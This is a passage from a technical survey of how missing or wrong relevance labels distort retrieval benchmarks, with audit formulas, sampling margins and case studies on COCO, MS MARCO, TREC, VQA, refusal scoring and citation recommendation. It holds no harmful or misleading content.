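An audit can estimate how often the first result is acceptable without labelling the whole collection. Call a query a hit if the recorded item comes first and a miss otherwise. Let $R$ be Recall@1, $a$ the share of misses where the first result is acceptable, and $b$ the share of hits where the recorded item is wrong. Hits with a correct record contribute $R(1-b)$ and acceptable misses contribute $(1-R)a$, so the share of queries with an acceptable first result is

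$$V = R(1-b) + (1-R)a.$$

This is the same quantity as $v$, but the formula also allows for wrong records.

Stone, Soltau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance*, provide the numbers for COCO. Their image-retrieval model, developed at Google DeepMind, had a Recall@1 of 56.3%. They had expected a larger improvement over earlier models, so they examined the failures. They drew 500 at random and asked three people whether each returned image was an appropriate match for the caption. By majority vote, 70.2% were. If every hit was correct, then

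$$V = 0.563 + 0.437 \times 0.702 = 0.870.$$

About 87% of the model's first results were therefore acceptable, and $h$ was 0.563/0.870, or 0.65.

Stone and colleagues attribute both the 56.3% and the 70.2% to "our model", but they also report closely related versions with Recall@1 of 51.9% and 54.1%, and they do not specify which version the annotators judged. If they judged one of these, the same calculation gives a $V$ of 85.7% or 86.3%, so the uncertainty makes little difference.

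The assumption that $b$ is 0 could matter more, because the annotators judged only failures. With $b$ at 3.6%, the rejection rate from Chun and colleagues' study, $V$ falls to 85.0%. The true $b$ may be lower, since a recorded image that a model ranks first is more likely than most to fit its caption. Stone and colleagues also noticed captions that matched no image in the dataset. Every system fails on those queries, so even a perfect ranker would have a $V$ below 100%.

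#### How many results to audit

The sampling error in $a$ affects only the part of the score that comes from misses. With $n$ misses in the audit, the 95% margin for $V$ is approximately

$$1.96\,(1-R)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

If a sample of 200 COCO misses had the same 70.2% acceptance rate, the margin would be 6.3 points for $a$ and 2.8 points for $V$, giving an interval for $V$ of 84.2% to 89.7%. The actual audit used 500 misses, which reduces the margin for $V$ to 1.8 points. These intervals treat $R$ as exact, which is right for a fixed test set where the system has answered every query. They do not account for annotator mistakes or the unknown value of $b$.

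To estimate $b$, an evaluator has to audit some hits as well. The formula for $V$ is a case of the stratified estimator in Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. Their method divides a model's outputs into groups, samples each group at random, and weights the results by group size. With $n_m$ misses and $n_h$ hits, and ignoring a small correction for the finite test set, the variance is

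$$\frac{(1-R)^2\,a(1-a)}{n_m} + \frac{R^2\,b(1-b)}{n_h}.$$

For a given number of judgements, the variance is lowest when the sample sizes for misses and hits are proportional to $(1-R)\sqrt{a(1-a)}$ and $R\sqrt{b(1-b)}$ respectively. With the COCO figures and $b$ at 3.6%, this means auditing about two misses for every hit. An audit of 200 misses and 100 hits would have a margin of about 3.5 points. That is wider than the 2.8 points for misses alone, but it includes the uncertainty about wrong records. If none of the 100 hits were found to be wrong, $b$ could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual rule of dividing 3 by the sample size.

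Some evaluators will prefer to keep auditing until the interval is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval is no longer reliable if the auditor checks it repeatedly and uses the results to decide when to stop. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) instead uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid at every sample size, so the auditor can stop at any time.

#### Why each system needs its own audit

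Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) found in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* that $a$ can vary too much between systems to be measured once and applied to a whole leaderboard. They ran four retrievers on 858 questions from multi-turn conversations and looked at cases where the top five documents included none of the recorded ones. A language model judged whether those five documents still contained the answer. The documents did in 28% of such cases for the weakest retriever, 45% and 68% for the next two, and 72% for the strongest. Other language models gave different percentages, but these also rose with the strength of the retriever.

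Here a hit means that a recorded document appears anywhere in the top five. The strongest retriever had an $R$ of 0.82. Using its own $a$ of 0.72 and setting $b$ to 0 gives a $V$ of 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.72 = 0.95. Using the weakest retriever's $a$ instead would give 0.87, so applying that same correction to every system would underrate the strongest by 8 points.

Kochergin and Konovalov also tested whether the unrecorded documents were useful. For three of the retrievers, they had a small language model answer the questions using the documents. It answered 62% to 67% correctly when the judge had rated the documents sufficient, and 23% to 30% when the judge had rated them insufficient.

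#### Correcting for the judge's errors

Correcting a side-by-side test took one error rate, but an audit needs two, since a judge may reject good items more or less often than it accepts bad ones. Suppose a judge accepts a share $s$ of truly acceptable items and a share $f$ of unacceptable ones. Choi and colleagues use a standard correction from medical screening, in which an observed acceptance rate $q$ implies a true rate of

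$$\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

If the COCO annotators accepted 95% of suitable images and 20% of unsuitable ones, the observed 70.2% would become (0.702 − 0.20)/0.75, or 66.9%. $V$ would then be 85.5% instead of 87.0%.

The values of $s$ and $f$ must come from items like those in the audit. Beňová and colleagues had an expert check a sample of o3's judgements on COCO. In that sample, o3 accepted only 65% of the matches that the expert accepted, but it accepted 76% of the images that SigLIP2 ranked first. With $s$ at 0.65 and any smaller $f$, the correction gives an impossible true rate above 100%. The expert's sample covered only 24 queries and included candidates from anywhere in the models' top tens. A system's first result is probably a clearer match than most of these, so o3 would recognise it more often.

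### How new labels can lower nDCG

New labels can never lower Hit@k or MRR, but they can lower nDCG. Suppose a system ranks the only recorded item first, so its nDCG@10 is 1. Judges then find two more acceptable items, both of which the system ranked below 10. The top ten results contribute the same sum as before, but an ideal ordering would now have correct items at ranks 1, 2 and 3:

$$\mathrm{nDCG@10} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.631 + 0.5} = 0.469.$$

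Labelling another relevant item can lower nDCG@10 on a query while Hit@10 stays at 1. On a query where the recorded item is at rank 12 and the newly labelled one is at rank 2, Hit@10 rises from 0 to 1 and nDCG@10 from 0 to 0.39. Across a benchmark, Hit@10 can therefore rise while nDCG@10 falls.

Even a new label inside the top ten can lower nDCG. If a system scores $s$ with one recorded item, and judges label a second item at rank $r$ within the top ten, the new score is

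$$\frac{s + 1/\log_2(r+1)}{1.631}.$$

When the recorded item is at rank 3, $s$ is 0.5. A new label at rank 7 or better raises the score, one at rank 8 leaves it unchanged, and one at rank 9 or 10 lowers it.

The effect can be large when each query gains many labels. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) added 29,824 correct labels to seven search datasets, raising the average from about two per query to ten. Hit@10 rose for all 25 systems they tested. For a query with ten correct passages, the sum for an ideal ordering is 4.54, so a system that ranks one of them first and finds no others has an nDCG@10 of only 0.22.

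The lower nDCG is a better measure for someone collecting evidence, who loses useful material when a system misses nine good passages out of ten. For someone who needs only one answer, those misses don't matter, and Hit@1 or MRR on the fuller labels is more relevant.

But these metrics separate systems less well as the labels become more complete. According to *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (2023), two rankings are more likely to tie on reciprocal rank when a query has more relevant items. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) describes a related problem in the 2021 evaluation, which had so many relevant passages that the organisers ran out of judging resources. The passages left unjudged made the nDCG@10 of any new system uncertain.

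### Which metrics are most sensitive

With one recorded item per query, the score a perfect ranker loses depends on the metric. It loses the most under Recall@1 and mAP@R, and less under nDCG@10 than under MRR. It loses nothing under Hit@10 until a query has more than ten acceptable items, but Hit@10 scores rank 10 the same as rank 1.

The second column below gives a perfect ranker's expected score when the dataset records one of five equally good items. The third gives the most credit it can earn on a query that has only one acceptable item and whose recorded answer is wrong.

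| Metric | One of five good items recorded | Wrong record | Effect of adding correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 (Hit@1) | 0.20 | 0 | Hit@1 rises or stays the same |
| mAP@R | 0.20 | 0 | Can rise or fall |
| MRR@10 | 0.46 | 0.50 | Rises or stays the same |
| nDCG@10 | 0.59 | 0.63 | Can rise or fall |
| Hit@10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Rises or stays the same |
| Recall@10, as the share of correct items found | 1.00 | 1.00 | Can rise or fall |

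## Checking whether the order of systems survives

Defenders of single-label benchmarks often accept that the scores are too low but argue that the benchmarks still rank the systems in the right order. The right order would be enough for a researcher who only wants to know which of two rankers is better. The order survives if the missing labels affect every system about equally, and evaluators can check this by relabelling some of the results.

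### The case for trusting the order

Craswell and colleagues, who ran the MS MARCO leaderboards, worried that neural rankers might learn quirks of the sparse labels and lose their gains under a slightly different judging scheme. The TREC Deep Learning track tested this by letting participants train on MS MARCO's labels, then having NIST assessors grade many passages per query on a four-point scale. Rankers trained on the sparse labels still did much better than older methods. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) compares the two sets of labels on the same queries and finds that systems that did well on one also tended to do well on the other. Where the two disagree, the organisers trust the NIST grades, because real users will not share every preference in the training labels.

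The organisers are not sure why the sparse labels work this well. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* says that nobody should expect the recorded passage to be the best answer. It suggests the source of the passages may matter. Bing's rankings drew on information that TREC participants do not have, such as billions of past queries, so the recorded passages do not favour any particular academic method. If that is right, an acceptable result is about equally likely to match the record whichever system returns it, and Recall@1 will usually order the systems correctly.

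The large number of queries also helps keep the order stable. On the passage leaderboard, the leading system came first in 72.7% of Craswell and colleagues' 1,000 resamples and never fell below third. They also split the queries into random halves 100 times and compared pairs of systems on each half. For 91% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the statistical test, the results from the two halves matched on both which system was better and whether the difference was significant.

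An order of systems that is repeatable with the same kind of label could still change with better labels. On the 500 queries that Arabzadeh and colleagues sampled, their 16 systems ranked in exactly the same order as on the leaderboard's hidden test set. When the systems were scored against the preferred passages for those same queries, tau with the original order was only 0.65.

Mackenzie, Petri and Moffat (2021), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the MSMARCO Passage Collection*, tested the defence by adding labels. They used each recorded passage as a search query and counted the passages most similar to it as correct too. They then rescored 75 systems. Scores rose, but the order hardly changed. A version of tau that gives more weight to the leading systems stayed above 0.9 even with 20 extra passages per query. They also read some of the added passages for 20 queries, and judged 16 of the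 20 second-ranked passages and 14 of the 20 tenth-ranked ones to be at least about as good as the recorded passage.

This experiment is limited because the added passages resemble the recorded one. A system that ranks the recorded passage highly will probably rank the added ones highly too, while a system that finds good answers of a different kind gains little from the new labels. The experiment could therefore easily miss the systems scored most unfairly under the original labels.

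Labels can also differ on many individual items without much effect on the order of systems. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) compares reference labels with those of Jev, an automatic judge. Agreement on individual items ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 across datasets, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the two datasets used to compare 16 systems, tau was between 0.90 and 0.93. But most disagreements were between neighbouring grades, which is a milder fault than leaving a good answer unlabelled.

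### Corrections and gaps in visual question answering

A similar problem arises when a benchmark compares a model's written answer with a recorded one. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. Asked which airline a jet belonged to, the model answered "Air France", and the benchmark marked this wrong because the recorded answer was "Airfrance".

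The researchers collected the answers that official scoring had marked wrong for six models on six benchmarks, and had a language model judge whether each was acceptable. People checked 570 of these answers and found that 97.6% of those the judge had accepted were acceptable. Correcting the scores changed the order of the four open models on only two benchmarks, TextVQA and DocVQA. On each, two neighbouring models swapped places.

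Ye and colleagues still warn against relying on small gaps between models. On three benchmarks, the average correction was larger than the smallest gap between neighbouring models: 9.2 points against 1.4 on ST-VQA, 4.9 against 0.3 on TextVQA, and 2.4 against 0.5 on DocVQA.

But adding the same correction to every model leaves all the gaps as they were. Two models swap places only if their corrections differ by more than the gap between them. The scores of individual models show how this worked out for the closest pair on each benchmark and for the two pairs that swapped:

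| Benchmark | Models, official leader first | Official lead | Lead after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | Gemma3, Llama-3.2 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| TextVQA | Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| TextVQA | Llama-3.2, InternVL3 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| DocVQA | Qwen2.5, InternVL3 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| DocVQA | InternVL3, Llama-3.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 |

The closest pair on each benchmark moved further apart, and both swaps involved models that had been more than a point apart. The new leads are only 0.1 and 0.2 points, roughly 5 and 11 questions, so it would be fairer to call the swapped pairs tied. The audit therefore supports the defence on the broad order, but an official lead of about a point is weak evidence of which model is better.

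### Where the order fails on MS MARCO

Craswell and colleagues found one warning sign in their separate set of 45 queries, which had TREC labels as well as sparse ones. The top system on the document leaderboard ranked fifth or sixth on these queries under the TREC labels, depending on the metric. Part of this drop came from the change of queries, since the system ranked only fourth by MRR and third by nDCG@10 on the same queries under the sparse labels. The researchers suggest that some competing systems had an advantage because they had been trained on the previous year's TREC labels. The official baseline, 38th on the leaderboard, remained significantly worse than the top system under both kinds of label.

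Yan and colleagues found a much larger drop. They scored 63 systems from the 2021 Deep Learning track against more than 10,000 side-by-side judgements on 50 queries. The system with the highest MRR on the MS MARCO labels ranked just below the median on people's preferences. Yan and colleagues suggest that its developers' long experience with MS MARCO may have hurt it on the preference judgements. The leaderboard's organisers had worried about this kind of overfitting to quirks in the labels.

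To test whether the recorded passages were arbitrary picks from among the good answers, Yan and colleagues created random labels. For each query, they randomly chose one of the passages with the highest TREC grade as the only correct answer, and they repeated this 1,000 times. The best system's MRR was between 0.12 and 0.22 on these labels, but 0.37 on the MS MARCO labels. The rankers were therefore placing the recorded passages higher than other passages with top grades.

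One explanation is that the recorded passages are better than the average top-graded passage. Another is that rankers trained on the editors' choices have learned to recognise what editors pick. The best MRR on the passages that people preferred was also high, at 0.39, although the systems had not trained on those labels. This lends some support to the first explanation, because it shows that rankers can rank better passages higher without such training. The top MS MARCO system's below-median result supports the second.

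The random labels also show how much of the disagreement could be due to chance. In 95% of the trials, tau between MRR on the random labels and nDCG@10 on the full TREC grades was between 0.49 and 0.74. For the MS MARCO labels it was 0.51, just above the bottom of that range. With one label on each of only 50 queries, even a fair choice of label gives a rather unreliable order. Thousands of queries would average out this noise, but they would not remove an advantage that some systems gained by learning the editors' habits.

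### Why strong systems can lose most

As rankers improve, they at first place the recorded passage higher. Arabzadeh and colleagues point out that once a ranker regularly finds passages better than the recorded one, its MRR can fall because it will rank those passages higher.

Pooled labels have a related problem, because scoring normally treats everything outside the pool as wrong. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) notes that most test collections are older than neural rankers, so their pools include no results from such systems. A new system gets no credit for good answers that the old systems missed, while one that works like the old systems will mostly return items that already have labels.

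A deep enough pool can prevent this. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested TREC-8, a 1999 collection for which assessors had judged an average of more than 1,700 documents per query. They ran three neural systems and two newer keyword systems on it, pooled the results with those of old systems that had not contributed to the original pools, and had assessors judge the 3,842 documents that had no labels. Only 158 of these, about 4%, were relevant. Across 134 systems, tau between the orders before and after the new labels were added was above 0.99.

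This result is weak evidence about benchmarks with one label per query. On MS MARCO, most of the top-ranked unlabelled passages that Qu and colleagues read were acceptable, so adding labels could change the order of systems far more.

#### Rank1 on the 2019 Deep Learning track

Rank1 is a family of rerankers, models that reorder the results of a first search. Each one writes out its reasoning about a passage before deciding whether the passage is relevant. *Rank1* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes on the queries from the 2019 Deep Learning track (DL19), and at first the models scored far below older rerankers. The NIST labels for DL19 come from pools of the top ten results of each contributing system, including neural ones, but many of the passages Rank1 placed in its top ten had no label.

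The researchers then labelled the unjudged passages in every model's top ten and rechecked those that counted as errors, 295 labels in all. This reversed most of the order:

| Reranker | Top-ten results with a label | Unjudged results found relevant | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankLLaMA 13B | 96.1% | 12 of 17 (71%) | 0.772 | 0.769 |
| RankLLaMA 7B | 96.1% | 12 of 17 (71%) | 0.762 | 0.769 |
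| MonoT5 3B | 91.2% | 19 of 38 (50%) | 0.720 | 0.748 |
| Rank1 7B | 83.5% | 61 of 71 (86%) | 0.661 | 0.786 |
| Rank1 32B | 81.9% | 69 of 78 (88%) | 0.660 | 0.801 |
| Rank1 14B | 82.3% | 66 of 76 (87%) | 0.648 | 0.776 |

After relabelling, all three Rank1 models moved from the bottom half of the table to the top half. Tau between the old and new orders is −0.43, excluding the pair of RankLLaMA models, which tie in the new order. The 2019 labels had helped validate the MS MARCO leaderboard, but by 2025 they were themselves too incomplete to compare these models.

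Weller and colleagues judged their own models' results, and they do not describe hiding which model returned each passage. Lenient judging would have favoured Rank1, which had at least four times as many unjudged passages as RankLLaMA. The changes to existing labels cannot explain the reversal, because they affected 5% to 7% of the top-ten results for every model. An independent team might find smaller gains for Rank1. The original scores are still unreliable, because up to 18% of a Rank1 model's results counted as wrong when no one had looked at them.

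### False misses in the scoring of refusals

Kochergin and Konovalov studied a case in which missing labels affect more than the retrievers. A retriever finds five documents, and a language model, called the reader, should answer from them or refuse if they are insufficient. Judging every set of documents would be expensive, so a convenient shortcut is to count a set as insufficient if it contains none of the recorded (gold) documents.

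One of their examples is the question of why glucose meters detect glucose but not sucrose. A retrieved document explains that the meter relies on an enzyme specific to glucose. The gold document contains the same passage word for word, but the retriever did not return that document. The shortcut therefore marks a reader wrong for answering correctly and right for refusing to answer.

The researchers tested the shortcut on 858 turns from 211 conversations, using four retrievers. The first was a keyword search on the current turn alone, and the second added the conversation so far. The third, Fusion, combined three keyword searches that used text written by a language model. The fourth, a hybrid, added a neural retriever to Fusion. The researchers gave an open language model, phi-4, the reference answer and had it judge whether each set of documents supported the answer's main content. The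 precision of "no gold document" is the share of sets without a gold document that phi-4 judged insufficient, excluding those it judged partly sufficient.

| Retriever | nDCG@10 | Gold document in top five | Precision of "no gold document" (phi-4) | Precision in blind audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, current turn | 0.18 | 28% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Keywords, with history | 0.44 | 65% | 0.44 | 0.62 |
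| Fusion | 0.55 | 77% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Hybrid | 0.59 | 82% | 0.10 | 0.21 |

For the hybrid, then, when the gold document was missing, the retrieved documents were insufficient only one time in ten. Precision fell partly because strong retrievers rarely return insufficient documents. Phi-4 found 386 insufficient sets for the weakest retriever and 42 for the hybrid. But the shortcut also became worse at distinguishing insufficient sets from sufficient ones. The share of insufficient sets it caught, minus the share of sufficient sets it wrongly flagged, fell from 0.52 to 0.15.

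#### Checks on the judge

For the blind audit, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 judged 250 sets of documents without seeing which retriever had found them or whether they contained a gold document. A third run settled disagreements. The first two runs agreed on 97% of the sets, but this shows only that one model is consistent with itself. The audit found the same downward trend as phi-4, with somewhat higher precision for every retriever.

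Kochergin and Konovalov ran a negative control to test whether the judges would accept almost anything. They paired each question with documents the hybrid had found for a different conversation in the same field. Phi-4 accepted 35 of these 858 sets (4.1%), and a second large judge accepted none. Four smaller models accepted between 6.8% and 30.7%, so their verdicts are less reliable. Correcting for phi-4's errors lowers the hybrid's share of false misses only from 72% to 70%.

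The control does not rule out leniency towards documents that are on the right subject but fail to answer the question. The reader test helps here, because a small reader answered far more questions correctly from documents that phi-4 had rated sufficient. When the researchers gave it the same questions with no documents, it answered 1% correctly, which shows that its correct answers depended on having the documents. This does not show that the reader lacked the knowledge, because it had been told to refuse without documents and nearly always did. The researchers did not run the reader test on the hybrid's results.

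Some false misses can be identified without a judge. For Fusion, 16.4% of the sets without a gold document contained a nearly word-for-word copy of a gold document, compared with 1.6% for the weakest retriever. Other answers came from documents the benchmark's builders had selected as difficult wrong options for the same question, and these accounted for 41% of Fusion's false misses.

#### Which comparisons change

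The four retrievers keep their order after correction. If every set with a gold document is sufficient, counting the false misses as successes raises their success rates from 28%, 65%, 77% and 82% to about 49%, 81%, 93% and 95%. The weakest retriever gains about 20 points and the strongest only about 13, because the strongest has far fewer misses to correct, even though a larger share of them are false. So strong systems don't always lose the most points to false misses, although the hybrid's lead over Fusion shrinks by about half after correction.

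The scoring of refusals changes much more. Kochergin and Konovalov measured how well each reader's confidence separated sufficient from insufficient sets of documents, using the chance that a randomly chosen sufficient set gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen insufficient one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the hybrid's documents, all three readers scored between 0.50 and 0.54 under the shortcut. Under phi-4's labels, the 4-billion-parameter reader scored 0.72 and the 8-billion one 0.68.

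The shortcut can also rank the wrong system first. For keyword search with history, the retriever's top score seemed to be a better sign of sufficient documents under the shortcut than any reader's confidence, by 0.73 to 0.63. This is expected, because the shortcut records whether the retriever found the gold document. Under phi-4's labels, the 4-billion-parameter reader's confidence scored highest, at 0.74. Across 258 such comparisons, replacing the shortcut with phi-4's labels changed the direction or statistical significance of 75, including 13 that reversed direction. Replacing phi-4's labels with those of the other large judge changed 25 and reversed none.

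On a second benchmark, MTRAG, where people chose the relevant passages, precision fell from 0.72 for the weakest retrievers to 0.50 for the strongest. MTRAG also records passages that its annotators saw and rejected, and phi-4 accepted only 8% of these. People have not checked most of the false misses in the two benchmarks. Another limitation is that the auditor belongs to the same model family, Claude, as the model that wrote the search text for Fusion and the hybrid.

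### A procedure for checking the order

An evaluator can test a leaderboard without relabelling all of it:

1. Choose the leading systems, plus several from further down.
2. Draw a random sample of queries, and use the same queries for every system.
3. Pool the systems' top results with the recorded items, and have judges label them without knowing their source.
4. Score every system on this sample twice, once with the old labels and once with the new ones. Using the same queries both times keeps changes in the sample from looking like effects of the labels.
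5. Compute tau for all the systems, and again for the leaders alone.
6. For each pair of neighbouring systems, compare the difference between their corrections with the gap between their official scores.

Step 5 needs two values because overall tau can be high even when the order of the top systems has changed a lot. With 16 systems there are 120 pairs, so a tau of 0.90, the lowest value for Jev, means that six pairs changed order. The top four systems form six pairs, so their order could be completely reversed and overall tau would still be 0.90.

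Voorhees and colleagues caution that tau moves in large steps when there are few systems, and that meaningless differences in score can change it. When tau is computed for only the five leading systems, a single swap lowers it from 1 to 0.8. It is better to list the pairs that swapped, with the score gap for each.

For step 6, suppose system A officially leads system B by $g$, and relabelling adds $c_A$ to A's score and $c_B$ to B's. The corrected lead is

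$$g + c_A - c_B,$$

so B overtakes A only if $c_B - c_A$ is greater than $g$. Under Recall@1, each correction is the share of queries with an acceptable first result minus the share where the recorded item comes first.

The sample has to be large enough to measure this difference. If relabelling changes one system's score but not the other's on 10% of queries, about equally often in each direction, the 95% margin for the difference in corrections is approximately $1.96\sqrt{0.10/n}$ for $n$ queries. This is 2.8 points for 500 queries, and reducing it to one point would take about 3,800. A modest audit can show that a five-point lead would survive relabelling, but it often can't show which of two systems a point apart is better. Judges can skip queries where both systems return the same first result, since any new label there changes both scores equally.

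The new labels may also favour the systems that contributed to the pool. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) checks for this with a leave-one-group-out test. For each team in turn, the test removes the documents that only that team's systems found, ranks all the systems again, and compares the two orders. One of its measures, TauAP, gives more weight to changes near the top of the ranking. If a team's systems fall sharply without their own contributions, a future system with equally unusual results would probably be underrated too.

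For any system added later, the evaluator should report what percentage of its top results have labels. On DL19, 96% of RankLLaMA's top results had labels, compared with 82% for the largest Rank1 model. An evaluator could have measured this difference before relabelling any passages.

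## Handling citations and clicks as records

The checks so far assume that the recorded item is somebody's answer to the query. This is true of MS MARCO, whose editors marked a passage because they had used it to answer the question. But an author who cites PyTorch, a software library, is crediting a tool, and a person who clicks on a film has chosen among the few films on the screen. Citations and clicks are easy to collect in large numbers, but the people who made them were not answering the question that a benchmark built on them uses to score systems.

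### Grading the papers that authors cite

Tests of citation recommendation normally use a paper's reference list as the answer key, so a suggestion counts as correct if the paper cites it. In *Citation Recommendation Using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis*, McNamara and Ramlan (2025) note the common objection that, if authors' citing habits are biased, a system gets no credit for suggesting uncited papers that are just as good or better.

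Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, had a language model grade the answer key. They used 250 computer science papers from June 2025, with 9,204 references in total. For each paper, a search system collected a large pool of candidates from keyword searches and the bibliographies of the papers it found. Several rerankers then ordered the candidates. One of the two strongest was Qwen3, a model that turns texts into vectors and compares them. The other averaged Qwen3's scores with those of a language model that wrote arguments for and against citing each candidate.

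If a paper had 40 references, the researchers compared them with each reranker's top 40, since a longer list would contain more weak results. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, graded every item from 0 to 5 for relevance to the paper's subject.

| List | Grade 0 or 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 10.4% | 38.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 | 0.3% | 13.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 with written arguments | 2.0% | 10.2% | 87.8% |

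Sahu and colleagues count grade 3 or higher as at least moderately relevant, which puts the rerankers about 35 points ahead. This lead depends heavily on the cut-off. A grade 2 candidate treats the paper's subject as a secondary matter but can still be worth citing. If grade 2 is the pass mark, 89.6% of the human references pass, and the rerankers lead by only 8 to 10 points.

The design of the comparison also favours the rerankers. Each one picks the few dozen candidates that look closest to the citing paper's subject, and the judge then grades closeness of subject from the same evidence: the full text of the citing paper, but only the title and abstract of each candidate. An author may have cited a paper for a method on its sixth page, which neither the rerankers nor the judge are given.

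Many of the citations with low grades are reasonable. The judge gave a 1 to ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs, in a paper on recognising the phases of surgery, and to PyTorch in a paper on the safety of language models. Adam, a standard training algorithm, and ResNet, a widely used image model, also scored 1. Sahu and colleagues accept that such citations are defensible, but they find it harder to defend reference lists in which nearly half the items score this low or only slightly higher. They suggest showing future judges the passage that contains the citation. This would help when the abstract alone doesn't indicate why a work is cited, as with a paper on multi-agent language models that cites work on asset pricing.

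The researchers used only one LLM judge and had no human ratings to check its grades against. This matters because LLM judges can share blind spots with the models they grade. The study also covers only computer science, and only references that appear on the preprint server arXiv.

The grades are therefore good evidence that a reference list is a poor standard for judging which papers are about a subject, but weak evidence that the rerankers' lists would make better bibliographies. Someone compiling a bibliography also needs the papers on the software and training algorithm they used, and a judge grading by subject would mark a system down for suggesting those.

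Scoring searches for related work against reference lists probably counts many relevant results as misses. Qwen3's first result was in the citing paper's reference list in only 37% of cases, yet the strongest rerankers' first results had an average grade of about 3.7 out of 5. Even so, the reference lists and the judge's grades put the rerankers in much the same order. Qwen3 placed the most papers from the reference lists in its top 20 (16.8%), followed by the version with written arguments (14.7%) and a reranker that used the arguments alone (9.6%). The judge's average grades for the top 100 results give the same order. For the top ten, the two leaders swap places, but their averages are almost equal.

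### Citing colleagues

Sahu and colleagues suspected that authors favour people they know. They used OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, to measure how closely each citing paper's authors were connected to those of each reference. The distance is 0 if the two papers share an author, and 1 if a citing author has previously written with a cited author.

| List | Distance 0 | Distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
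| Human references | 5.13% | 7.02% |
| Qwen3 | 2.05% | 5.36% |
| Qwen3 with written arguments | 1.92% | 4.98% |

The first column mostly describes self-citation, because the researchers define distance 0 as the papers having an author in common. They summarise the column by saying that humans are 2.5 times as likely to cite a direct collaborator, but for papers by past collaborators, at distance 1, the human rate is only 1.3 to 1.4 times as high.

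This habit also does not explain the low grades. On a scale from 0 to 100, human references at distance 0 averaged 56.1 for relevance, those at distance 1 averaged 52.6, and more distant ones averaged about 51. Removing references to colleagues would slightly lower the human average and widen the gap. Authors often continue their own earlier work, so their previous papers can be highly relevant. But a system could raise its benchmark score by learning to suggest the author's own papers, which the author least needs help finding.

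### Asking people to reconsider a citation

Experts sometimes change their minds about which references matter most in a paper. In *From Citations to Contributions*, Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026) asked annotators to pick the four most foundational references in each of 50 papers. The annotators had written the papers or knew the research area well. The researchers then showed them four references that a model had ranked highly and asked whether they would change their selection.

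In about 78% of cases, the annotators said they would include at least one of the model's suggestions. In about 21%, they said they had overlooked an important reference. Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that some of these changes may come from anchoring, the tendency to move towards a suggestion one has seen. They therefore kept the original choices for their evaluation. A control group that reconsidered its choices without suggestions, or with random references from the same paper, would have shown how much anchoring mattered. The 21% is probably the safer figure, since admitting an oversight is a stronger statement than agreeing that a suggestion is reasonable.

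The four references that Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked highest included at least one of the expert's four in 90% of papers, but on average they matched only 1.72 of the four. Ebrahimi and colleagues think many papers have more than four references that could reasonably be chosen, so with an answer key of only four, a system can lose credit for a choice the expert would have accepted.

#### Wikipedia's news citations

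On Wikipedia, a citation has the clearer purpose of supporting a particular statement, so it is easier to ask whether another source would do. In *Finding News Citations for Wikipedia*, Fetahu, Markert and colleagues (2016) built a system that searches about 20 million news articles and suggests which to cite for a given statement. They tested it on statements that already had a news citation. When only the recorded citations counted as correct, its precision (the share of suggestions that were correct) was 0.67.

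The researchers then took 11,803 suggestions that this test had counted as errors and paired each with the recorded article. Three crowd workers judged each pair without being told which article was the recorded one, and the two appeared in random order. The workers said which article was an appropriate citation, or whether both or neither were.

| Articles judged appropriate | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
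| Both | 4,506 | 38.2% |
| Recorded article only | 3,768 | 31.9% |
| Suggested article only | 2,287 | 19.4% |
| Neither | 1,242 | 10.5% |

The workers accepted 57.6% of the supposed errors. If every recorded citation is counted as correct, the earlier audit formula gives 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.576 = 0.86, which matches the corrected precision Fetahu and colleagues report.

The 0.86 may be too high, because the workers rejected the recorded article in 29.9% of the pairs. If the same share of the system's hits were bad, its precision would be 0.67 × 0.701 + 0.33 × 0.576 = 0.66, about the same as the uncorrected 0.67. The true precision is probably well above 0.66, since a hit is an article that both an editor and the system chose. Agreement between workers was also only 64%, so some of the rejections must be mistakes.

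The recorded citations did better against the alternatives than the MS MARCO passages did. When the workers accepted only one article of the pair, they accepted the recorded one 62% of the time.

A later system, SIDE, flags weak Wikipedia citations and suggests replacements. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (2022) reports a test on the 10% of claims that SIDE rated least likely to be supported by their existing source. People preferred SIDE's first suggestion to the existing citation over 60% more often than the reverse. Because SIDE selected these claims, the result does not apply to typical citations. But it suggests an efficient way to audit a dataset, in which a model picks out the most doubtful records and people check those first.

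### Feedback only on what people have seen

In a recommender system, the query is a user's history, and the recorded items are the things the user later watched, bought or rated highly. Researchers usually hide some of this activity and test whether a system can predict it. More than 70% of published recommender studies rely on such historical data, according to a count cited in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026).

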